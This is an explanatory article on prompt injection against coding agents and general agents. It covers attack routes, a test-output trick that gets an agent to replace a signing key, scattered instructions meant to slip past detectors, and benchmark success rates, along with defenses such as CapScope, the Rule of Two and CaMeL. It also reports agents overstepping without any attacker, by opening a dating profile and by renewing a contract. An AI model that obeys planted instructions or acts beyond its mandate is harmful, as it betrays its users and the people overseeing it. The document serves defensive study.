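# Prompt injection in coding agents and general agent tools such as Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw

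## What coding agents and general agents do, and what prompt injection is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing the next action. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read a software project, edit its files, run its tests and return a finished change. General agents such as the open-source OpenClaw do similar work with email, calendars and chat accounts. Both kinds read a lot of text, much of it from people the user has never met.

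In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, and the text leads the model to follow instructions that neither the user nor the operator (the company or developer who set the system up) authorised. The agent then carries out the attacker's instructions for a few steps or the rest of the task, using the access its user gave it.

Programming tools were not always vulnerable to this. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a survey of the attack literature, dates code completion from 2020, chat assistants from 2022 and agents from 2024. An attacker who corrupted a completion tool could put a bad suggestion in front of a programmer, who still had to accept and run it, whereas an agent can accept and run the code by itself.

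### The agent loop

The model chooses what to do, and the software around it, which developers call the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness in Codex works. The harness first combines its own instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine and the user's message into a prompt. The model responds with either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which revises its plan and responds again. The cycle stops when the model replies to the user instead of requesting another action, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

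A model's context is all the text it has available at a given moment. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a page the agent read at its third call is normally still there at its thirtieth. The context has a size limit, and when a conversation nears it, the harness compacts the history into something shorter. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may then be lost.

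Codex labels each item in the opening prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and it adds the output of a tool call as a separate type of item. But a role only indicates how much weight the model should give an item. The model still reads one continuous sequence, and nothing in the loop forces it to treat a command's output as information rather than instructions.

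### One request, call by call

Suppose a programmer works on a public project on GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code. Somebody has filed an issue there, which is a public report of a bug. The programmer gives the agent a link to it and types one sentence: fix this bug and open a pull request, meaning a proposed change for the project's maintainers to review. Before the first tool call the context already holds the vendor's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the project's own standing guidance for agents and that one sentence from the user. A plausible run then goes like this:

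| Call | What the agent does | Whose text enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the bug report | A stranger's |
| 2 | Reads the comments under it | Strangers' and project members' |
| 3 | Searches the code for the function that the report mentions | The project's |
| 4 | Reads the file that contains the function | The project's |
| 5 | Runs the tests | Output from the project's code and from outside packages it uses |
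| 6 | Searches the web for the error message | Strangers' |
| 7 | Reads the introductory document of one outside package | The package authors', who are strangers to the user |
| 8 | Edits the faulty file | The harness's confirmation |
| 9 | Runs the tests again | The same mixture as in call 5 |
| 10 | Uploads the change and opens the pull request | GitHub's reply |

Four of the ten calls bring in prose by strangers, and two more bring in output that strangers' code can shape. Text labeled "the project's" may also come from strangers, since public projects accept outside contributions. Attackers don't need to break in to supply any of this. The weakest attacker whom Maloyan and Namiot consider has no access to private repositories (a repository is a project's stored code and history) and can only post issues, comments and pull requests or publish web pages. That is enough to plant text in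 most of the sources the table attributes to strangers. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains the danger to customers with the same situation, in which a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue whose description may contain hidden instructions.

How much of the run the user sees depends on the settings. With the usual Codex defaults on a local machine, the agent searches, edits and runs tests inside the project folder without asking for approval. Call 10 needs the network, so Codex stops and asks. The user may not look closely at the run until this point, when the agent has already finished reading.

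### The parts of a harness

A project can keep standing guidance for agents in an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. The file typically covers how to run the tests and which style to follow. Bolin reports that Codex collects standing user instructions from several sources and enters them with the user role, the same rank as the message the user types. An instruction file is often stored in the repository with the code, so anyone who can get a change into the repository may be able to edit it.

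Memory is the notes an agent itself keeps from one session to the next. Claude Code saves what it has learned, such as the user's preferences, and loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes when a session starts. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task. Claude Code reads short descriptions of the available skills at the start of a session and reads a skill's full text only when it uses that skill. People share skills through public registries, and some of those skills have been malicious. Instruction files, memory and installed skills make up an agent's persistent state, and a change to any of them can remain after the task in which it was made.

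The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server may offer data to read, ready-made instructions or actions to perform. It also supplies the descriptions the model uses to learn what each tool is for, and it can change its list of tools during a conversation. Connecting an agent to an outside service can therefore give it new abilities, and it also adds text written by someone else to the agent's context.

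The harness has three main controls against these risks. A permission prompt stops the agent and asks the user whether an action may go ahead. In automated review, a second model makes that decision instead. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach, regardless of what the model tries to do or what the user wants.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the automated reviewer in Codex checks only actions that would otherwise have needed the user's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. Actions that stay inside the sandbox get no extra check. The reviewer looks for signs of data theft, hunting for credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destruction, and if the review itself breaks down, the action does not run. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, so tools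 from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. Codex always asks before a destructive MCP call, but it identifies destructive calls by a label that the tool supplies, which offers little protection if an attacker wrote the tool.

Claude Code also takes snapshots of files before it edits them, so a user can undo a bad edit. The snapshots cannot undo a sent message or a change to a remote database.

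### Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a command-line program, and the name now covers several products, including a code editor extension and a cloud service. The local version runs in a sandbox on the user's machine. By default, it can write only to the current project folder and temporary directories, its commands have no network access, and its web searches use an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. OpenAI says the index reduces exposure to injected text but still tells users to treat search results as untrusted. The cloud version runs in a container that OpenAI manages. It has network access while it installs the project's dependencies, then loses that access and any configured secrets before the agent starts work, though customers can turn internet access back on. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the setup for its own staff,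 which has a mandatory sandbox, automated review and a network policy that requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

Codex is now used by more than just programmers. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users. About a fifth were knowledge workers, who used it to make reports, spreadsheets and contracts, and users were increasingly running several tasks in parallel. By August the figure was 20 million, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site that relies on a post by the head of Codex and on CNBC's reporting. The two figures probably count different things, because OpenAI had by then merged Codex into ChatGPT, and CNBC's figure covered the company's coding and office agents together.

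Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. It started in the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, and people now also use it from a desktop app, code editors, a browser, Slack and the automatic pipelines that build and test software. In a terminal session, it can reach the project's files and run any command that the user could run. A manual mode asks the user before every file edit and shell command, but recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in an automatic mode. In this mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. As a result, many users in late 2026 are asked for approval far less often than they would be in manual mode.

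Anthropic's stock-market filing gives an example of how far delegation can go. According to the filing, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing. Anthropic made this claim while preparing to sell shares, and it concerns Claude in general, not Claude Code alone.

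The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It was called Clawdbot in January 2026 when Anthropic complained about the trademark, and Steinberger renamed it twice within a few days, to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. In February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 at the end of August.

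Users run OpenClaw on their own machines, connect it to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or another company, and talk to it through a messaging app such as Signal, Telegram or Discord. Small businesses and freelancers use it to research prospects and keep customer records. It needs access to the user's email, calendar and messages to be useful. A coding agent that stays in its project folder can do harm there, but an agent with access to someone's inbox can read private correspondence and write to other people in that person's name.

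OpenClaw 2.0 changed the installation, memory, skills, automations, security and collaboration features, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). It was easier to set up and let several people share a session. However, it did not turn on a sandbox automatically, and shared sessions had no network or file-system boundaries. Development has continued quickly. The notes for an October release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), list support for small applications delivered over MCP and a way to discover installed skills.

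### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system's own input. For example, a customer might write something to a shop's chatbot that makes the model abandon the shop's instructions, which makes the shop the victim. Indirect prompt injection, the main worry for coding agents and general agents, arrives in material that the agent reads while working, such as the bug report or the web page in the run above. The victim is usually the user, who made a reasonable request and may never see the text that changed the outcome.

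Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the basic weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection". The programmer Simon Willison popularized the name "prompt injection" that September. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against several systems.

Planted text can do harm only if the model reads it and acts on it, and a sandbox or a wary user may still stop the action first. Reported attack success rates can refer to different stages of this process, so a high rate in one test and a low rate in another do not necessarily contradict each other.

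Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In jailbreaking, someone, usually the user, tries to make a model ignore its maker's safety rules and produce, for example, instructions for a weapon. An injected instruction may not break any safety rule. Programmers have good reasons to ask agents to read a configuration file or post its contents to a website, but the same request is an attack when it comes from someone who has no authority to direct the agent. A model that is very hard to jailbreak may therefore still be easy to inject, though some attackers combine the two techniques.

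Ordinary malware is code that does damage when a computer runs it, whether or not a language model is involved, while injected text has no effect until a model reads it. An attack can use both. An injection can cause an agent to install malware, and a malicious skill can package deceptive instructions with a harmful script. A virus scanner that checks the script may not flag the instructions, because they are written in ordinary language.

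An agent can also overstep with no attacker involved. In February 2026 a computer science student said that his OpenClaw agent had made him a profile on a dating platform and begun screening matches without his explicit direction. He had set it up to explore what it could do and to join sites for agents. Nobody appears to have planted an instruction; the agent had a vague task and a lot of access. Such a case can look exactly like an injection, because the agent may take the same actions in both. To tell them apart, an investigator has to check whether something the agent read triggered those actions.

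## Why repeated tool calls give an attacker more openings

A chatbot that summarizes a web page reads one text by a stranger and gives one answer. In the ten-call run above, six calls brought in text that strangers had written or could influence, and the agent chose what to do next after each of them. This gives an attacker more places to plant an instruction and more chances for the agent to act on it. A longer run also gives a complicated attack more chances to fail.

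### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection is a related problem that arose long before language models. An attacker enters part of a database command into a web form field, such as the surname box, and a badly written site runs it along with its own command. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text.

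Parameterized queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer fixes the command in advance and passes user input, such as a surname, separately, so the database engine never treats the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden line asking for approval, both the recruiter's request and the hidden line influence the prediction.

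Developers can train a model to give outside text less weight, mark where that text begins and ends, or screen it with a detector. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not make one, so they lower the chance of an injection without ruling it out. He thinks there may well never be a remedy as complete as the one for SQL injection. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026), which compared seven programs that connect models to tools, also calls the weakness structural.

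David C prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can trick into using those privileges for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so a designer should expect the trick to work sometimes and decide in advance how much the model may do.

### From a tool result to an action

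A planted instruction can change an agent's next action and, through that action's result, the ones after, whereas in a model that only writes summaries it could at worst spoil a summary. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that retrieved documents and tool responses can shape an agent's behavior as directly as the user's own instructions. Almalki and Masud's survey, *A Security Analysis of Long-Horizon Agentic AI Systems* (2026), notes that false or malicious content that enters at one stage may influence decisions much later, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Huang and colleagues note that in Continue, an open-source coding assistant, one injected tool output can set up further injections.

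The agent also acts with its user's privileges. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) calls this ambient authority, meaning the agent only has to name a file or program to act on it or run it. The harness checks whether the user has permission to do this, which is usually the case. The check is the same whether the instruction came from the user or from a comment in a stranger's code.

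Checking each action separately can miss an attack, because harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. Reading a private file is normal for a coding agent, and so is opening a pull request, but an agent that does both can publish the file. Some attacks consist entirely of ordinary work. Bouras and colleagues describe a programmer who asks an agent to fix failing tests in a login module. An attacker has tampered with a test so that its output includes an official-looking notice that the signing key has changed, along with a new key that the attacker supplies. If the agent puts the new key in the code, the attacker can later forge logins. The edit is to an ordinary source file in the part of the project that the programmer asked the agent to repair, so no list of forbidden files or commands would stop it.

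OpenAI's guide describes a case with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew it so that invoice processing isn't interrupted. The company allows payments to this vendor, and the amount is within the limit. Software that checks only the payment would therefore allow the renewal, even though renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

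### How exposure grows with the number of items read

A little probability shows how much the number of items matters. Let n be the number of outside items the agent reads, h the share of them that are hostile, and p the chance that a hostile item succeeds. Any given item then produces a successful attack with probability hp and does not with probability 1 − hp. If the items are independent of each other, none of them succeeds with probability (1 − hp)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

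P = 1 − (1 − hp)^n

Nobody knows h and p for ordinary users, so the values here are assumptions. If attacks would succeed 10% of the time without a filter and the filter stops 95% of them, p is 0.5%. With that p and every item hostile (h = 1), P is 9.5% for 20 items and 39% for 100. This is closer to a red-team test, where an attacker gets many tries at the same agent, than to a programmer's normal day. If one item in a hundred is hostile (h = 0.01), P is only about 1% even for 200 items.

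A 1% risk per task is still high for someone who delegates work all day, because P reaches about 63% after 100 tasks. The odds are even better for an attacker, since one web page can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read it and p is 0.5%, the attacker can expect about 50 successes and may not care which agents they are. Willison objects to commercial filters on similar grounds. Vendors often claim that their filters catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

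The formula assumes that each item succeeds or fails independently. In practice, a model that ignores one planted instruction will probably ignore a similar one ten calls later, so extra tries help the attacker less than the formula implies. Suppose that one agent setup in ten is weak, with p = 5%, and that the attack never works on the other nine. The average p is still 0.5%. With 100 hostile items, P averages about 10% across all the setups instead of the 39% the formula gives, but an attack on the weak setup is almost certain to succeed.

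Other kinds of dependence make the true risk higher than the formula's estimate. An attacker can learn from failures and change the wording, which raises p from one attempt to the next. David C expects attackers to need this sort of practice and advises companies to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of it. Planted text also stays in the context while the agent keeps working, so a single item may get another chance to influence the agent at every later decision, and in later sessions too if the agent saves it to memory. An attacker can also raise h by filing bug reports with a particular project and waiting for its maintainers to hand them to their agents. The formula therefore probably overstates the danger from untargeted attacks and understates the danger from a patient attacker with a chosen target.

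The value of p also depends on where the injected text appears. In one part of an experiment by Bouras and colleagues, the agent carried out an injected action in 11 of 15 runs when it came from the project's AGENTS.md file, but in only 4 of 15 when it came from a source code comment and 4 of 15 when it came from test output. The groups are too small for exact comparisons, but one instruction file may deserve more suspicion than several source files.

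### Length also works against the attacker

The formula counts an attack as a single event, but many attacks need several steps to go right after the agent reads the planted text. The agent may have to find a certain file, open it, copy part of it somewhere else and send it off. If k steps must go right and each does so with probability r, the attack succeeds with probability r^k. Errors therefore compound over a long attack, as they do over a user's long task. With r = 0.9, the probability of success is about 0.53 for six steps and about 0.28 for twelve.

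This is a good argument against elaborate attacks, but it doesn't show that long tasks are safe. The user's task determines n, the number of items the agent reads, while the attacker's goal determines k. A task with 200 tool calls may give the attacker 200 places to put text, and the attacker can still pick a goal that takes one or two actions, such as a single edit that changes a key in a source file. A longer task then raises n without raising k.

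The figure r^k is also calculated as if any single failure ended the attack, but agents often try again. In the same test by Bouras and colleagues, one set of 75 runs used a harness with strict permissions. The model proposed the injected action in 34 of those runs, and more than once in 27 of the 34. Users want an agent to keep trying when a command fails, but this persistence also helps attackers.

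An attacker who does need a long chain of tool calls can give the agent one explicit instruction or scatter instructions over several sources. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a trade-off between these options that gets worse as the task gets longer. One explicit instruction gives the attacker good control because it tells the model the whole goal. But to keep the agent on course over many steps, the attacker must make the instruction detailed or repeat it, and detectors look for such text. Scattered instructions don't look suspicious individually, but the agent must come across them in the right order and carry each one into its next plan. Missing one can end the attack. *ECLIPSE* cites three earlier studies that also found scattered instructions less reliable.

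Suppose a detector stops 70% of explicit malicious instructions, so 30% get through. If an attacker instead scatters an instruction in four pieces, each with an independent 80% chance of doing its part, the whole attack works about 41% of the time. At 70% per piece, it works only 24% of the time, and the explicit instruction is the better choice. Better detectors therefore give attackers a reason to scatter their instructions. Better agents do too, because a model that keeps track of a long task more reliably will also join the pieces more reliably.

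Zhao and colleagues study an attacker who is the agent's own user and can also alter tool descriptions. An outsider who can only file a bug report has much less control and should find it harder to scatter instructions.

### What a hijacked agent can reach

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known account of when an injection becomes dangerous. The three conditions are that the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data to the outside. When all three hold, an attacker can get the agent to fetch the private data and send it to him.

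An agent that can load an image from a web address, or show the user a link to click, can send private data out by putting it in the address. A single tool can also supply all three parts. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports, read private repositories and create pull requests. He lists over a dozen products in which researchers found holes of this type between 2023 and 2025, and he says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route used to send data out. Blocking that route did not make the models any harder to inject.

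A vendor can block the route by which data leaves its own product, but it can't foresee every combination of tools that users put together, and MCP makes combining them easy. One server may give access to the user's files, another may fetch web pages and a third may post messages, and each may be reasonable by itself. Willison was still using the label in 2026, when he filed posts under it about OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Claude Code's automatic mode.

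The trifecta describes data theft, but sabotage requires only untrusted text and permission to edit, as the signing-key example shows. The agent doesn't need private data or a way to send anything out. Coding agents are well suited to sabotage because other people use their output. A bad change in a shared repository reaches everyone who builds on that code, and the person who asked for the bug fix may be the last to notice.

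Shell access makes theft and sabotage easier. Bouras and colleagues call running commands the broadest power a coding agent has, since an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install software. A developer's machine also often holds stored credentials, such as the keys that let programs log in to a cloud service. In its guide, OpenAI advises companies to issue short-lived credentials limited to one task and to keep longer-lived ones out of the model's context. It also notes that stopping an agent does not cancel a credential that another service has already accepted. An attacker who has copied a key can keep using it after the user closes the session.

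### Least privilege and sandboxes

If some injections will always succeed, the obvious response is to give the agent fewer permissions to misuse. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. David C recommends a strict version from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. An agent that has just read a stranger's email may then do only what the stranger could have done without the agent.

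This rule would severely limit a coding agent. In the ten-call run, the agent opens a stranger's bug report at the first call. Under the rule, it could then post a comment but not edit the maintainer's code, which was the point of the task. Any practical version has to let the agent keep some privileges that the people who wrote the text it reads don't have.

Bouras and colleagues built one such version, called CapScope. Before the agent reads any of the project's files, a separate model call is given only the user's request and the file names, and predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary software checks the prediction and sets it as a fixed upper limit. Several agents with different permissions then do the work. One runs the tests and cannot edit source code, while another edits the code. The harness checks every action against the permissions of the agent that requested it.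 In the signing-key example, the agent that reads the doctored test output isn't permitted to make the edit.

They compared CapScope with three looser arrangements on five small Python repairs, planting the same kind of instruction in five different places:

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user may do | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
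| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions had almost no effect because the injected actions were ordinary ones that were not on it. A policy written for the task helped somewhat, but it allowed every agent to do anything that any part of the task required. Giving each agent its own permissions helped far more. The model still proposed the injected action in nearly half of the CapScope runs, so the improvement came from blocking actions rather than from making the model harder to fool.

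The main drawback was slower runs. On average, they took more than twice as long as runs without limits, partly because the model kept trying after a refusal and five runs hit the fifteen-minute cutoff. Seven repairs failed. In two, CapScope had not granted a permission that the repair needed. In two others, the agent that found the right edit was not allowed to make it, and the job was never passed to the agent that was. The last three had working code but ran out of time. These results come from one model, qwen3.5-flash, working on tiny projects. Bouras and colleagues expect missing permissions to cause more trouble in large refactorings and other long jobs, where it is harder to predict what the agent will need.

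CapScope also leaves gaps that only a sandbox can fill. If an agent is allowed to run the tests, it runs whatever code they contain, and a sandbox without network access removes that code's most direct way to send data out.

How much this helps depends on what stays outside the sandbox. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) considers an imagined developer who runs a booking service and lets OpenClaw answer support emails. A malicious customer who wants other customers' records must both take control of the agent and get the data out. The paper rates the likelihood of each part by the attacker's easiest route, and uses the lower rating for the whole attack. It combines this rating with the harm the attack would do.

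With default settings, the risk rating is very high. Running the agent's commands in a container with no network access does not change the rating, because OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the container and the agent can still send email. The rating falls to moderate only when the developer also restricts who can receive email and strips suspicious links from the agent's replies. None of these measures makes it harder for an attacker to take control of the agent, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails. The ratings are expert judgments on a coarse scale, not test results, but they show why a user should ask which of the agent's tools a sandbox covers.

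Restrictions like these also block some useful work, and a benchmark may not measure that loss. An agent without network access can't install a missing package or read the current documentation. An assistant that can write only to approved addresses can't answer a new customer. OpenAI's guide warns that controls that interfere with legitimate work can push people toward tools with fewer controls, which would leave the company worse off than a looser policy that people accept.

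### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties and cannot start over in a fresh session, the agent must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developers need some other reliable check. Property C is broader than the last part of Willison's trifecta because it covers any change the agent makes, so the rule addresses sabotage as well as theft.

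Developers can choose which property to give up. An email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or ask the user before it sends anything. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. Meta's example is an agent that first browses the internet without access to anything private, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. Its context may still contain untrusted text, but the agent can no longer send the data out.

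Useful coding tasks often need all three properties. The agent in the ten-call run reads strangers' text, works on a machine that may hold the user's credentials, and opens a pull request. Meta's coding example gives up property A. Its agent may work on internal systems and change them, but the harness filters everything the agent reads by author. This might suit a large company whose code comes mostly from its own staff, but a programmer on a public project would lose bug reports, web search and outside packages' documentation.

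An agent that keeps all three has to ask a person for approval, and Meta concedes that this fits badly with agents that work in the background. Meta also says that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Users are more likely to do this when the rule requires approval more often.

### Separating the plan from the data

A more radical defense is to stop untrusted text from influencing the plan at all. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, not a language model, carries out the plan and tracks where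 each piece of data came from.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send some meeting notes to the address in her accountant's latest email. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the notes there. Text planted in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the email.

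The attacker could still change the address. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, explains that isolating the planner doesn't protect the data that goes into a correctly chosen tool call. CaMeL therefore runs a small program, called a policy, before each call. The policy checks the tool, its inputs and the recorded origin of those inputs, then allows or denies the call. In the example, it could refuse to send private notes to an address that came from an untrusted email. This gives finer control than a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox that permits email will let through a plausible message containing stolen data.

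On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks such as email, banking and travel booking, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all injection attacks with comparable task performance. Maloyan and Namiot report that it achieves provable security on 77% of the tasks. Provability matters more than the percentage because the protection does not rely on recognizing attacks, whereas a detector's success rate can collapse when attackers adapt to it. CaMeL's protection still requires someone to write the right policies.

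CaMeL's planner must write the code that reads a tool's result before the tool is called, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the result first and then work out how to read it. Somebody therefore has to document the exact form of every tool's output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, calls this a modest, one-time effort for a given set of tools. That seems fair for a company with a stable set of services, but less so for a user who installs a new MCP server every week.

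Long, open-ended tasks are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer's desktop. On AgentDojo, a CaMeL plan contains about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, the points where the program chooses between alternatives. In the main version for desktop tasks, the average plan needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, because the planner had to prepare in advance for whatever might appear on the screen. About 24 of those branches depended on a language model's judgment. At each of these, untrusted text cannot add a new action but may affect which planned action the agent takes.

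Fixing an unfamiliar bug is probably even harder to plan this way, because an error message can point almost anywhere in a project, whereas a desktop program has a limited number of screens. The right eighth call depends on what the agent read in the first seven, and CaMeL gets its security by removing that dependence.

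## Benchmarks of attacks spread over many steps

Researchers measure the success of multi-step attacks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and attacks that they can run the same way against many agents.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 644 attack cases in 28 simulated environments, including email, Slack and online shopping. The attacker acts several times during a run and can adapt to what the agent does. The benchmark allows between 5 and 20 of these attack turns, depending on the kind of attack. Most earlier benchmarks planted text once and checked whether the agent obeyed it.

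### Five kinds of attack

In two of AgentLAB's five attack families, the attacker is the agent's user. In intent hijacking, the user persuades the agent over several messages to carry out a harmful task. In tool chaining, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look ordinary.

In the other three families, the attacker controls something the agent reads. Objective drifting uses text that nudges the agent toward a different goal. One shopping agent was instructed to choose the cheapest suitable shirt. It paid $13.71 in a run without the attack, but $49.99 after reading product pages with planted sales talk. The more expensive shirt was still the right size and under the $70 limit in the user's request, so the user would have seen no obvious sign that anything had gone wrong.

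Task injection adds the attacker's task to the user's. The planted texts make some intermediate steps look necessary, so the harmful action seems to follow from the work the agent is already doing. In one case, the user asked the agent to read a web page, and the agent ended up changing the membership of a Slack workspace. In memory poisoning, the fifth family, the attacker plants false notes that affect a later session.

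Jiang and colleagues ran the attacks against agents built on six models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 86.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
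| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 15.8% | 43.1% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 38.8% |

Every model did worst on tool chaining, but in that attack the user is the attacker. The last three columns matter more to an honest user, and the models differ widely on them. The paper's overall average for each model mixes the two kinds of attacker. For GPT-5.1, the paper gives this average as 69.9%, but the five figures in that row average 60.2%.

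### More attack turns

Jiang and colleagues compared task injection, which spreads an attack over several turns, with an older attack that uses a fixed message claiming to be important. Task injection did much better on some models, raising the success rate from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1. The rate barely changed on Gemini 3 Flash (41.0% to 43.1%), and both attacks failed every time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-5.1 result is the most worrying because a developer who tested only the fixed message would have thought the model nearly immune.

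However, the two attacks differ in more than the number of turns. The staged attacker could watch the agent's actions and reasoning and rewrite the planted texts over several rounds, while the older attack used the same template throughout. An attacker who put the same effort into improving a single message might have closed part of the gap.

Jiang and colleagues therefore varied the number of attack turns and the number of rewriting rounds separately, for both intent hijacking and task injection. On GPT-4o, the success rate of task injection rose from 0% with no attack turns to about 80% with five. On Qwen-3, it reached about 90% by the third turn and then leveled off. Extra rewriting rounds also raised success rates, but by less and more gradually. They conclude that the number of turns matters more than the number of rounds.

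That conclusion is based on the two models with the highest average success rates in the study. It may not apply to a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5, on which five turns of task injection never succeeded. Part of the rise is also automatic, because no attack can succeed with zero turns, and an attack that needs three planted texts can't finish if the limit is two.

The result is also weak evidence about long tasks, because the experiment gave the attacker more turns without making the user's task longer. An attacker who controls five of the texts in a ten-call task is in a stronger position than one who controls a single text, but it doesn't follow that a hundred-call task is more dangerous than a ten-call task.

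### ECLIPSE and LASE-Bench

Zhao and colleagues, who described the trade-off between controlling an attack and hiding it, built LASE-Bench to test their own attack, ECLIPSE. The benchmark has 120 malicious tasks and 198 simulated tools, and each task takes 5.5 tool calls on average. An attack counts as successful only if the agent causes all the main effects the attacker wanted.

The attacker, as before, is an authorized user who can also alter tool descriptions. In these tests he wants the agent to do something its operator has forbidden, and he controls the output of some tools. Zhao and colleagues argue that he could gain this control by publishing a malicious MCP server or by changing a server after people have approved it. The results therefore don't measure the risk to an honest programmer, who would not type the attacker's request. They are more relevant to a company that gives an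 agent to its staff or customers and relies on written instructions to limit what they can do with it.

The table compares ECLIPSE with a simple attack that states the malicious instruction openly. The filter is a separate language model that monitors the agent.

| Model or agent | Open instruction, no filter | ECLIPSE, no filter | ECLIPSE, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 78.3% | 96.7% | 69.2% |
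| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 95.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.5% | 93.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.8% | 85.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| OpenClaw | 29.2% | 68.5% | 61.7% |
| Hermes | 31.7% | 62.3% | 55.8% |

The first five rows use a basic harness the researchers supplied. The last two use the harnesses of OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source general agent. Claude Sonnet 5 refused the open instruction every time, but ECLIPSE still succeeded against it in more than three quarters of cases, so a model's record against crude attacks is a poor guide to how it will handle ECLIPSE.

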